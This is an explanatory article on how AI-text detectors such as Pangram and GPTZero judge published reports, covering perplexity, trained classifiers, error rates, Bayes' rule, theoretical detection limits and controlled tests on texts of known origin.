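# Detecting AI-generated text in published reports, and the limits of AI detectors used by outsiders

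## What AI-text detectors are and how they read a report

An AI-text detector is software that estimates, from the text alone, whether an AI model wrote it. Journalists, researchers and campaigners run detectors on reports by governments, consultancies and companies, often months after publication. On May 29, 2025, at a media outlet's request, the detection software company GPTZero ran one of its tools on the citations in the MAHA report, a US government document on children's health. The tool found most of the fabricated sources that the press reported, and several that nobody had yet identified.

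GPTZero worked on that report as an outside party, someone who has only the published document and no drafts, logs of chatbot use or access to the authors. A reporter who pastes a ministry's white paper into Pangram, a rival detector, is also an outside party. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes Pangram as popular among journalists. Outside parties can start only once a document is public, so there is always some discovery lag, the time between publication and the public report that AI wrote part of the document.

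### Three kinds of trace

The tool in the MAHA case examined references and did not estimate who wrote the prose. News stories easily blur that distinction because "AI detected" can refer to the style of the prose, invented references or stray bits of computer code. Each requires a different detection method.

AI-text detectors judge a text by its style. Language models favour some words and constructions more than people do. For example, Pangram (2025) found "delve" nearly 15 times more often in the AI writing in its datasets than in the human writing. But anyone can write "delve", as the company points out, so a detector has to add up many weak signals over a reasonably long passage. A flag is a detector's verdict that a document or passage is AI-generated.

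A fabricated reference is a citation to a source that does not exist. Language models produce them because they can easily compose plausible authors, titles and journals whether or not the article exists. Shmatko and Esau write in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work* that most look convincing at first glance, and that exposing them takes expertise or a long search. A reference checker automates the search by testing whether the cited sources exist and match their citations, without determining who wrote the prose. GPTZero sells both a detector and a reference checker, which also looks for poorly supported claims, according to GPTZero's *Citation Checker* page.

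AI-written reports with flawless bibliographies are probably becoming more common, though a report written by a person can also have a bibliography that a chatbot compiled. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that dedicated academic search tools built on AI almost never invent references. They sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and checking that the paper exists will not catch that error.

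Leftover machine markers are strings that a chatbot's software inserts and the author forgets to delete. One is "oaicite", a placeholder that ChatGPT uses internally for citations and that can survive copying and pasting. A reader can find it by searching the PDF, without a detector. Such a marker is much more direct evidence than style, since a person has no reason to type it. But an "oaicite" in one footnote shows only that the footnote passed through ChatGPT, not whether the rest of the report did.

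### Two errors and a threshold

A detector can flag a text that a person wrote, or miss a text that an AI wrote. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-generated. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it fails to flag. Suppose somebody runs a detector on 1,000 documents whose origin is already known, with these (invented) results:

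| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| An AI wrote it | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%. The false-negative rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Technical papers often report recall instead, which is the share of AI-written documents the detector flags, here 80%. The base rate, the share of all documents in the group that are AI-written, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

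Accuracy, the figure advertisements use most, is the share of all verdicts that are right. This detector is right in 971 of 1,000 cases, so it is 97.1% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the same documents.

A detector gives each text a score and calls the text AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the technical description of one version of the Pangram detector, gives a scale from 0 to 1. Text scoring up to 0.25 counts as human, text scoring 0.75 or more counts as AI, and text in between falls into one of two "AI-assisted" grades, divided at 0.5. Lowering a threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text, so neither error rate means much without the other.

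Pangram and GPTZero both prefer missing AI text to flagging human text, because they consider a false accusation more harmful than a missed case. Pangram calibrated its January 2026 version so that a false positive is five times less likely than a false negative. GPTZero changes low-confidence "AI" and "Mixed" verdicts to "Human" before the user sees them. An unflagged report may therefore still contain AI-generated text.

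The table also assumes that every document has a single author. Many reports are mixed text, which a person and an AI both wrote or edited. Some detectors have a "Mixed" label, but its meaning varies between detectors.

### Perplexity and burstiness

The first widely used detectors relied on a measurement called perplexity. A language model works by assigning a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity turns this around and measures how badly a model predicts a text that already exists. For a text of N words, w₁ to w_N, the formula is

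Perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word in view of the words before it, and the sum runs over all N words. This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, inverting the product and taking the Nth root.

GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* gives an example that can be shortened to "I am an AI assistant". If a model gave these five words made-up probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their product would be 0.0005. The inverse of that is 2,000, and the perplexity is the fifth root of 2,000, or about 4.6. The model's average uncertainty would be equivalent to a choice among four or five equally likely words. If the last word were "detector", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would rise to about 16. With "potato", at 0.00001, it would be about 40. Low perplexity suggests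 that a machine wrote the text, because a machine tends to pick words to which a similar machine would give a high probability. GPTZero's rule of thumb was that a document with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human.

Burstiness is how much the perplexity varies across a text. Four sentences with perplexities of 40, 42, 38 and 40 have the same average as four with 12, 85, 20 and 43, but the second set is far burstier. Tian reasons in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that a person may well write one machine-like sentence by accident but tends to vary wording and construction over a whole document, while a model applies the same rule for choosing words throughout.

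GPTZero launched on this principle in January 2023 and had half a million users within a week. The method needs little computation and no training examples. Researchers have since refined it. DetectGPT replaces words in a text with alternatives and measures how far the text's probability falls, on the theory that it falls further for AI writing. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models.

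Perplexity has two weaknesses as a sign of AI writing. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that it fails on human documents that were in a language model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. The model has seen the words before and predicts them easily, so the perplexity is low and the text is mistaken for AI writing. Government reports, which quote statutes and repeat standard clauses at length, seem vulnerable to the same mistake. Calculating perplexity exactly also requires the model that wrote the text. The makers of the most popular chatbots do not release theirs, so a detector has to substitute another model, usually an older and weaker one. When Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*,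 the best detector of this type caught about 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews, while Pangram and GPTZero each caught more than 95%.

### How a trained classifier learns

Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on examples rather than programmed with a formula for AI writing. Their developers show a neural network a very large number of texts, each labeled as human-written or AI-generated, and adjust the network until its answers match the labels. Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram Labs, the developer of Pangram, described the procedure in 2024.

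They started with about 28 million documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so they could be confident that people had written them. More than half were product and business reviews, and most of the rest were books and scientific papers. They set aside 4 million for testing.

Emi and Spero then paired each human text with an AI text, which they call a synthetic mirror. They matched the pairs in subject and length because the network might otherwise have learned to recognise the subjects that chatbots choose, or their usual length, instead of their prose. For a student essay, they asked a language model to suggest a title, then to write an essay under that title at the length of the original. They also removed giveaways such as an opening "Sure, here is an essay", because a network that can identify AI texts from such phrases won't learn to use other signs.

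The first round of training used up to 40,000 examples for each type of text. Adding more examples at random soon stopped helping, because most were too easy for the network to learn from. The developers therefore ran the partly trained network over the pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI-generated. They generated an AI mirror for each, added both texts to the training set and trained the network again, repeating the cycle until it stopped helping. On held-out human texts, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, with the largest reductions on email and Wikipedia articles.

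That held-out pool came from the same collections as the training texts, so the 0.02% figure is optimistic for texts unlike them. Neither Pangram's 2024 list of sources nor GPTZero's list of training data has a category for government, consultancy or company reports, although some may be among GPTZero's 8 million "web articles".

Developers also have to retrain detectors as new language models come out. In May 2026, Pangram told its users that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in recent weeks, and released an update to catch it (Pangram, 2026).

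### From PDF to verdict

*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the version of the software released that January processes an uploaded report. The software first extracts the plain text from the PDF. It accepts between 75 words and 75,000 characters at a time, so a 200-page report will not fit in one submission. The network can take in only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, perhaps 750 words of English, so the software cuts longer text into segments, called windows, and scores each one separately.

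Pangram makes two passes over a text. The first scores overlapping windows of a fixed size. The second uses finer windows where the score was uncertain or neighbouring windows disagreed, to locate the boundary between human and AI text. Pangram then groups consecutive sentences with similar scores into longer spans. Its resolution is about 75 words, so if a person has inserted two sentences into an AI paragraph, it may label the whole passage AI-assisted but cannot identify the two sentences.

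Each window comes back with a score between 0 and 1, a confidence level and one of four labels:

- **Human-Written** covers text with no AI help or a trivial amount.
- **Lightly AI-Assisted** means surface changes, such as corrected grammar, updated phrasing or a translation.
- **Moderately AI-Assisted** means that AI may have restructured the text, changed its tone or added details.
- **AI-Generated** is for text straight from a model, and also for human text that AI has rewritten so heavily that it has become the main author.

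Pangram learns the middle grades by training on human texts that an AI has edited. It measures how much the AI did by the distance between the original and the edited version.

Pangram's *Inference API*, the manual for programmers, includes a sample result for a whole document with the headline "AI Detected", the short verdict "Mixed", and fractions of 70% AI-generated, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human. A journalist could quote any of these, and each would leave readers with a rather different impression. The 70% is the share of the text labelled AI-generated, not the probability that AI wrote the report. An error rate for single windows also does not apply to whole documents. Saha and colleagues warn against extrapolating in either direction, because one author's habits may cause the same error in window after window.

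Pangram warns that bullet points, tables of contents, reference sections, instructions and templated writing, which are common in official reports, are more likely than ordinary prose to produce false positives. Emi and colleagues advise users to remove headers and footers and to submit a Word file or raw text where possible, since errors in reading a PDF can distort the result, but an outside party usually has only the PDF. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), reference sections and AI translations are still out of scope in the documentation for Pangram 4.1, the version in use in November 2026, so a newspaper that runs a whole report through the detector, including the bibliography, is using it against the maker's instructions.

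Detectors also change quickly. Pangram 4, which Pangram (2026) announced on July 29, is six times the size of its predecessor. *Pangram 4*, a guide by the software company eesel AI, describes windows of 512 tokens, half the earlier size. The same report could get different results in June and October, and a flag without a version number is hard for others to check.

### GPTZero since 2023

Published descriptions of GPTZero contradict each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that tested three detectors in June 2026, writes that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. That was true of the original product, but GPTZero says it moved to deep learning in autumn 2023 and stopped using both. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, confirms that the detector, like Pangram, is a neural network that learns from labelled examples. The confusion is understandable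 because Tian's old explanation is still online and still describes perplexity and burstiness as part of the product, beneath a note saying that they are gone. Epoch AI's measurements are unaffected because the institute only recorded GPTZero's verdicts.

GPTZero sorts documents into Human, AI and Mixed. The third class is useful because, as Adam and colleagues explain, a 50% score from a detector with only two classes is ambiguous. It could mean that AI wrote half the text, or that there is an even chance AI wrote all of it. With a Mixed class, the first case shows up as a high probability of "Mixed" and the second as a split between "Human" and "AI". The network also scores every sentence, and its training penalises sentence and document errors together.

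The paper divides its AI class into three subclasses: pure AI text, AI text that another program has paraphrased, and "Polished" text, which a person wrote and an AI then tidied up. Pangram would label light polishing Lightly AI-Assisted. If a civil servant wrote every paragraph of a report and had ChatGPT correct the grammar, one detector could label it "AI" and the other Lightly AI-Assisted, with both working as designed.

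GPTZero also splits long documents into non-overlapping windows and combines the window results into one verdict. The paper lists the average, the median and the maximum as possible methods but does not specify which the product uses. The choice hardly matters for a short essay, but it could decide the verdict on a 100-page report with one AI-written appendix, because an average would dilute the appendix's result while a maximum would apply it to the whole report.

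### Advertised accuracy

GPTZero advertises its current model, GPTZero 5.0, as 99.9% accurate, with a false-positive rate below 0.03%, or about 1 human text in 4,000. Pangram publishes different figures in different places. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, which varies with the kind of text. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company reports a false-positive rate of 1 in 24,000 for Pangram 4, with 99.66% of AI text caught. Pangram's homepage claimed 99.98% accuracy when eesel AI looked at it, the same figure that The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* had reported for a model one generation older.

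Pangram and GPTZero have each published tests of both detectors, and each company's detector does best in its own tests. In 2024, Emi and Spero of Pangram found that GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts. In 2026, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero found that Pangram 3.1 missed almost 13% of AI-written scientific abstracts, while GPTZero missed under 1%. The gap was wider on text put through paraphrasers and "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI prose to get it past detectors. GPTZero caught 93.5% of that text and Pangram caught 49.7%. Pangram now reports that version 4 catches 98.83%, but on a different set of humanizers.

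Outside tests support the claim that false positives are rare on ordinary prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), for example, found that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written documents with no false positives. The false positive rate on official reports is harder to estimate because the rate varies by genre. Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged 0.03% of English academic papers, 0.16% of how-to articles and 3.5% of poems. The company's list of test sets also includes recipes and film scripts, but no government or consultancy reports.

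## What the mathematics says a flag can prove

In the invented example of 1,000 documents, the detector flagged 89, and an AI had written 80 of them. A flag was right 90% of the time, although the detector was 97.1% accurate and wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the 90% figure from the base rate and both error rates.

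### Bayes' rule for flags

Let b be the base rate, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. Of all the documents in the group, a share b(1 − β) is AI-written and flagged, and a share (1 − b)α is human-written and flagged anyway. The chance that a flagged document is AI-written is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P(AI-written | flag) = b(1 − β) / [ b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α ]

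Suppose a campaign group runs a detector on 1,000 reports, and the detector misses 10% of AI-written reports and flags 1% of human-written ones. If 100 of the reports are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 human-written reports, so 90 of the 99 flags are correct. If only 10 are AI-written, it flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 human-written reports. Only 9 of about 19 flags are then correct, so a flagged report is slightly more likely to be human-written than AI-written.

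A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, roughly what Pangram advertises, changes the picture. The group should then expect about a tenth of one false flag in the whole batch. The table gives the share of flags that are right, still with a false-negative rate of 10%:

| AI-written reports per 1,000 | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
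| 10 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 90.0% |

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a document is AI-written by (1 − β)/α, which is 90 in the middle column and 9,000 in the right-hand one. Doubling the false-positive rate halves the resulting odds, whereas doubling the false-negative rate from 10% to 20% lowers them by only a ninth. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than the false-negative rate in deciding how far to trust a flag.

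Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.004% for its detector on academic essays. It compares this with the 0.51% reported by Turnitin, which checks student work for universities. At a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, Pangram expects 4 false flags from its own software and about 500 from Turnitin's. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how many of the papers are AI-written. If 1% were, and each detector caught 90% of those, a Pangram flag would be right 99.6% of the time and a Turnitin flag 64% of the time.

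An outside party seldom knows the base rate, which could be the share of AI-written documents among all government reports or among one ministry's reports this year. These shares may differ widely. If a journalist checks a report because its references do not exist, it comes from a group with a higher base rate than a report picked at random, so the same flag leaves a higher probability that AI wrote it. The journalist also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If the journalist became suspicious because the prose sounded like ChatGPT, the detector is reacting to the same prose, and its flag adds less evidence than the formula suggests.

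Using the formula also requires a definition of "AI-written". Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) point out in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that research on whole documents usually assumes a single author per text, and often doesn't specify how much AI text a document must contain to count. A report that is 30% AI text counts as AI-written under a 20% cut-off but as human-written under a 50% cut-off. The base rate and both error rates change with the cut-off, so all three must use the same definition.

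### The transposed probability

A detector's false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a text if a person wrote it. The reader of a flagged document needs the probability that a person wrote it, given the flag. Confusing the two is a common mistake, known in court cases as the prosecutor's fallacy. For example, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 does not mean that a given flagged document has a 99.99% chance of being AI-written.

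*Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by the moderator of a romance book community, treats the false-positive rate as the chance that a person wrote a flagged block of text. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, gets "~99.99%" for a single company document in the same way. With a false-negative rate of 10%, the two are equal only if about 53% of the documents in the group are AI-written. If 1 in 1,000 is AI-written, the chance that a person wrote a flagged document is 10%, a thousand times the advertised false-positive rate.

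With an error rate this low, the conclusion often holds despite the mistake. At a base rate of 1%, the correct figure is 98.9%, which most people would still call strong evidence. The 1 in 10,000 error rate is more open to doubt, because it has to hold for the kind of document in question.

### What a test with no errors establishes

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages. That does not put their false-positive rate at zero. A detector with a false-positive rate of p gets n independent human texts right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, set that probability at 5%:

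(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

If a detector flags none of the human-written texts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3 divided by the number of texts, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 495 texts, the limit is about 0.6%. A detector that wrongly flags 1 human text in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of making no errors in such a test. If 10 of 1,000 reports are AI-written and the detector misses 10% of those, a flag is correct 98.9% of the time at the advertised false-positive rate of about 0.01%, but 60% of the time at the 0.6% limit.

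Confirming a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human-written texts with none wrongly flagged. Confirming the rate of 1 in 24,000 that The Decoder reported for Pangram 4 would take about 72,000.

The rule also assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors, and acknowledges that the passages are therefore not fully independent. If a detector always treated an author's five passages alike, the test would effectively contain only 99 observations, and the limit would rise from 0.6% to 3%. The true limit is between these two figures.

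*Scanning for Pangram errors* describes a larger experiment by the moderator. To rule out Pangram having memorised old books, the moderator bought 45 that did not exist in digital form, scanned them and submitted all 2.9 million words. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and labelled one as AI and three as AI-assisted. All four contained text that the AI scanning software had made up, including a table in Chinese on a blank page, so scanning a paper report before checking it can add AI text that was not in the original. With no false positives in 8,029 segments, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,700 on the false positive rate, though the limit is looser if errors tend to cluster within books.

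Pangram's own tests are large enough to measure very low false-positive rates. Masrour and colleagues list results for about 474,000 human texts, with rates from 0.00% for speeches and film scripts to 0.49% for poems. The pooled rate is roughly 1 error in 2,500 texts, but poems account for about a third of the errors and less than 3% of the texts. The average therefore depends heavily on which kinds of text are in the sample. Some of the individual rates are also uncertain because they come from small samples. The 0.00% for speeches is based on 1,058 texts, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be almost 0.3%.

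Pangram's test sets leave out official reports. Showing that its detector wrongly flags at most 1 in 10,000 human-written reports of this kind would require testing it on 30,000 of them without a single false flag. Enough material exists, since governments published plenty of reports before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Many windows, many chances to err

A long report gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If each window is 359 words, the average for the scanned books, a 36,000-word report has about 100 windows. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written windows and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag in a human-written report of that length is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

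When a newspaper announces "AI passages" in a report because one window was flagged, the relevant false-positive rate is the 9.5% for the whole report, not the 0.1% for a single window. If 10% of reports contained AI text and the detector found it in 90% of them, only about half of such announcements would be right.

The calculation applies to the rule that flags a report if any of its windows is flagged. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI text in Chinese, averages the window scores instead. With 100 windows, a single bad one can change the average by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

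In practice, windows are not independent. They often overlap. In *C-HAT-Bench*, some detectors use windows of 512 tokens that start 256 tokens apart, so each shares half its text with the next. Windows from the same report can also share an author, a template and errors in extracting text from the PDF. Pangram's software removes outliers after scoring, according to Emi and colleagues, so a single false flag may never reach the user.

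Dependence between windows doesn't change the average number of false flags. A window error rate of 0.1% still means an average of one false flag per ten human-written reports of 100 windows, but the errors bunch together. If 99 in 100 human-written reports have ordinary prose, which the detector never flags, and the hundredth has an unusually stiff house style, which it flags in 10% of windows, the overall window error rate is still 0.1%. The chance that a human-written report has any false flag is about 1%, compared with 9.5% if errors were independent, but the stiffly written report has around ten.

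If errors were independent, ten flagged windows would be overwhelming evidence, because even five false flags among 100 windows would be a one-in-14-million event. But in the example with the stiff house style, ten flags is the expected number for a human-written report. The flags behind a headline such as "AI found in ten passages" all come from one document, so they may share one cause. An outside party can test for that cause by running the same detector on reports the organisation published before 2022. If those are also flagged, the house style is probably the cause.

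### An upper limit for any detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used two measures to work out how good a detector of any design could be.

The first is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) equivalently defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

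The second is total variation distance, or TV, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any set of texts, there is a probability that a human text falls in the set and a probability that an AI text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and the AI are equally likely to produce each text, and 1 if they never produce the same text. Suppose there were only three possible texts, which people write with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the AI with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The set containing only the third text gives the largest difference, so TV is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

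The bound follows in two steps. The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. On the graph, the detector's curve can therefore never rise above the line "false-positive rate + TV", or above 1. The area under that ceiling is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. The limit rises to 0.68 at a TV of 0.2, 0.875 at 0.5, and 0.995 at 0.9. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human texts only if the TV is at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of text hardly overlap.

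A flag can be reliable even when TV is small. Suppose that one AI text in ten contained the leftover marker "oaicite" and no human text did. A program that searched only for the marker would have an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, because it would miss nine AI texts in ten. Yet every text it flagged would be AI-written. A small TV limits how many AI texts a detector can find if it rarely flags human texts, but puts a much weaker limit on how reliable its flags can be.

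The bound is proven for any two distributions. The prediction that detection will get harder depends on a separate assumption, that better language models produce text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with two experiments. In one, larger neural networks imitated artificial three-token sequences more closely than smaller ones did. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced text closer to ordinary web text, but the researchers had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of words to measure the distance.

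That is thin evidence about modern chatbots, whose makers train them to be helpful in a recognisable manner, not just to reproduce the range of human writing. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on four models from 2024 and 2025 and found that Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.9979. Rearranged, the bound gives a TV of at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), which is about 0.94 here, so plain chatbot prose was still very far from human prose. A low AUROC would not have shown that the two were close, since an older open-source detector scored near 0.5 on many of the same texts.

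People who want to avoid detection can lower TV by rewriting the AI text or by training a model to imitate one author. Watermarks raise TV. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which can make its output easy to tell from human text even when it sounds natural. Tech Brew's *Is AI Disclosure Day here?* reports that Anthropic will embed one in all text from its chatbot Claude, to comply with an EU law that took effect on August 2, 2026. A watermark helps outsiders only if they have a tool to read it and nobody has reworded the text. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased passages carrying an earlier type of watermark, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

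### Does length rescue detection?

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but disputes the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. A detector that sees many samples from one source can add up differences too small to notice in any one of them. For example, if one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%, TV for a single toss is 0.1, and someone who guesses which coin was tossed after seeing one toss will be right 55% of the time. Guessing from the majority result is right about 84% of the time after 100 tosses and about 96% after 300.

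The same bound holds for n independent samples, except that TV is now the distance between whole collections of n samples. That distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed to tell the distributions apart is on the order of 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one sample. That is about 100 samples if TV is 0.1, and 10,000 if it is 0.01.

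The paper's experiments match the theory. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two independent passages from the same source instead of one. Existing detectors improved from around 50% to 90% as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, also criticises the original argument for ignoring the length of a text and the chance to collect more texts. The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues bound what a detector can do with one text, and assume that TV for that text is small or shrinking. Chakraborty and colleagues assume several samples from the same source, and in their main theorem they also assume that the samples are independent. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot,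 from which an investigator can collect as many posts as necessary.

A long report fits the second set of assumptions better than a student essay does, because it has thousands of sentences. Those sentences are not independent, but Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for text that consists of a series of topics with related sentences inside each. Detection is still possible in that case, given more text. If an AI wrote an entire 200-page report, the report's length should make that easier to detect.

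The assumption of a single source is harder to defend, since several people usually write an official report and an AI may have written only some of it. If AI sentences make up a tenth of a report and are scattered at random, the total variation (TV) distance per sentence between that report and a fully human one shrinks to a tenth, and a detector needs about a hundred times as many sentences. If they are all in one chapter, the other 180 pages provide no evidence of AI use.

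Both theorems also describe an ideal detector that uses the exact probabilities that a person and the AI would each produce a given text. Real detectors estimate these probabilities from examples. If training leads a detector to misclassify bureaucratic prose as AI writing, each additional page of it increases the detector's confidence in the wrong result.

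## Controlled tests on text of known origin

The error rates in Bayes' rule have to come from tests on texts whose origin is certain. Human texts are easy to find, because almost anything written before ChatGPT has a human author. Testers usually get AI texts by asking a chatbot to write them. The results depend a good deal on which texts the testers pick and how they count a verdict of "Mixed".

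### Plain human text and plain AI text

Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, compared four detectors in September 2025 and declared no financial interest in any of them. They considered the earlier independent tests out of date because they covered tools built on antiquated techniques. Their example was *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023), by Debora Weber-Wulff and seven colleagues.

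They took 1,992 human passages, all written before 2020, from public datasets. Novels supplied 1,000 of them, news articles 300, blogs 200, Amazon reviews 200, résumés 192 and restaurant reviews 100. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. Three of the detectors were commercial: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The fourth, RoBERTa, was a free program that its developers had trained on the output of GPT-2. With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

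| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

RoBERTa flagged nearly every passage, human or AI, so it missed little AI text. Pangram flagged no human passages, though by the rule of three its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages.

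Originality.ai did badly here mostly because of the threshold. It almost always gave an AI passage a higher score than a human one, but many of the AI scores were below the 0.5 threshold, so it missed 37% of the Claude Opus 4 passages. Jabarian and Imas therefore also looked for the threshold for each detector in each genre that gave the largest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. With those thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of AI texts for any genre and model, Pangram at most 2% and GPTZero at most 7%.

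These second figures overstate the performance of all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the test passages themselves. The best threshold also varied widely. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A journalist checking a white paper has no labelled passages for finding the best threshold and has to accept the default.

Of the six genres, résumés are probably the most like official writing, since they are formal and follow templates, which is known to cause false positives. With the fitted thresholds, Pangram and GPTZero both classified every human and AI résumé correctly. This is mildly reassuring, but the test included only 192 human résumés, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.6%.

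Each detector has its own scale, so a score of 0.7 from one is not equivalent to a score of 0.7 from another. To compare detectors, Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, which is the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. The user adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the text from any model, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of it. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 2.9%.

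GPTZero's collapse is less serious than it sounds. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the detector seems to give nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. No threshold in that range meets a cap of 0.5%, so the detector could meet that cap only by flagging nothing. The sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, because a single false flag would give a rate of 0.05%, five times the limit.

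The policy cap would suit a newsroom, which could decide before looking at any particular report how many wrong accusations per thousand documents it would risk. A newsroom could also afford the detectors, since Jabarian and Imas calculated that each correct detection cost about 2 cents with Pangram, 4 with Originality.ai and 6 with GPTZero.

When Epoch AI ran its own test in June 2026, both the AI models and the detectors were new. The 495 human passages were each about 500 words long and came in equal numbers from blogs, fiction and scientific papers by 99 well-known authors. All dated from before 2022, and a coding agent checked each passage against an archived copy of the source. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages in response to a plain request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. They wrote another 297 in the style of one of the 99 authors.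 Epoch AI took each detector's verdict at its default setting:

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| AI imitating an author, missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| – blogs (of 99) | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – fiction (of 99) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – scientific writing (of 99) | 25% | 24% | 29% |

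Pangram and GPTZero made two mistakes in total on plain text. GPTZero has probably improved since Jabarian and Imas tested it. At the false-positive rate they measured, it would have had only about a 3% chance of correctly classifying all 495 human passages. But the better result may also reflect Epoch AI's lack of short texts, on which GPTZero had made more mistakes in the earlier test.

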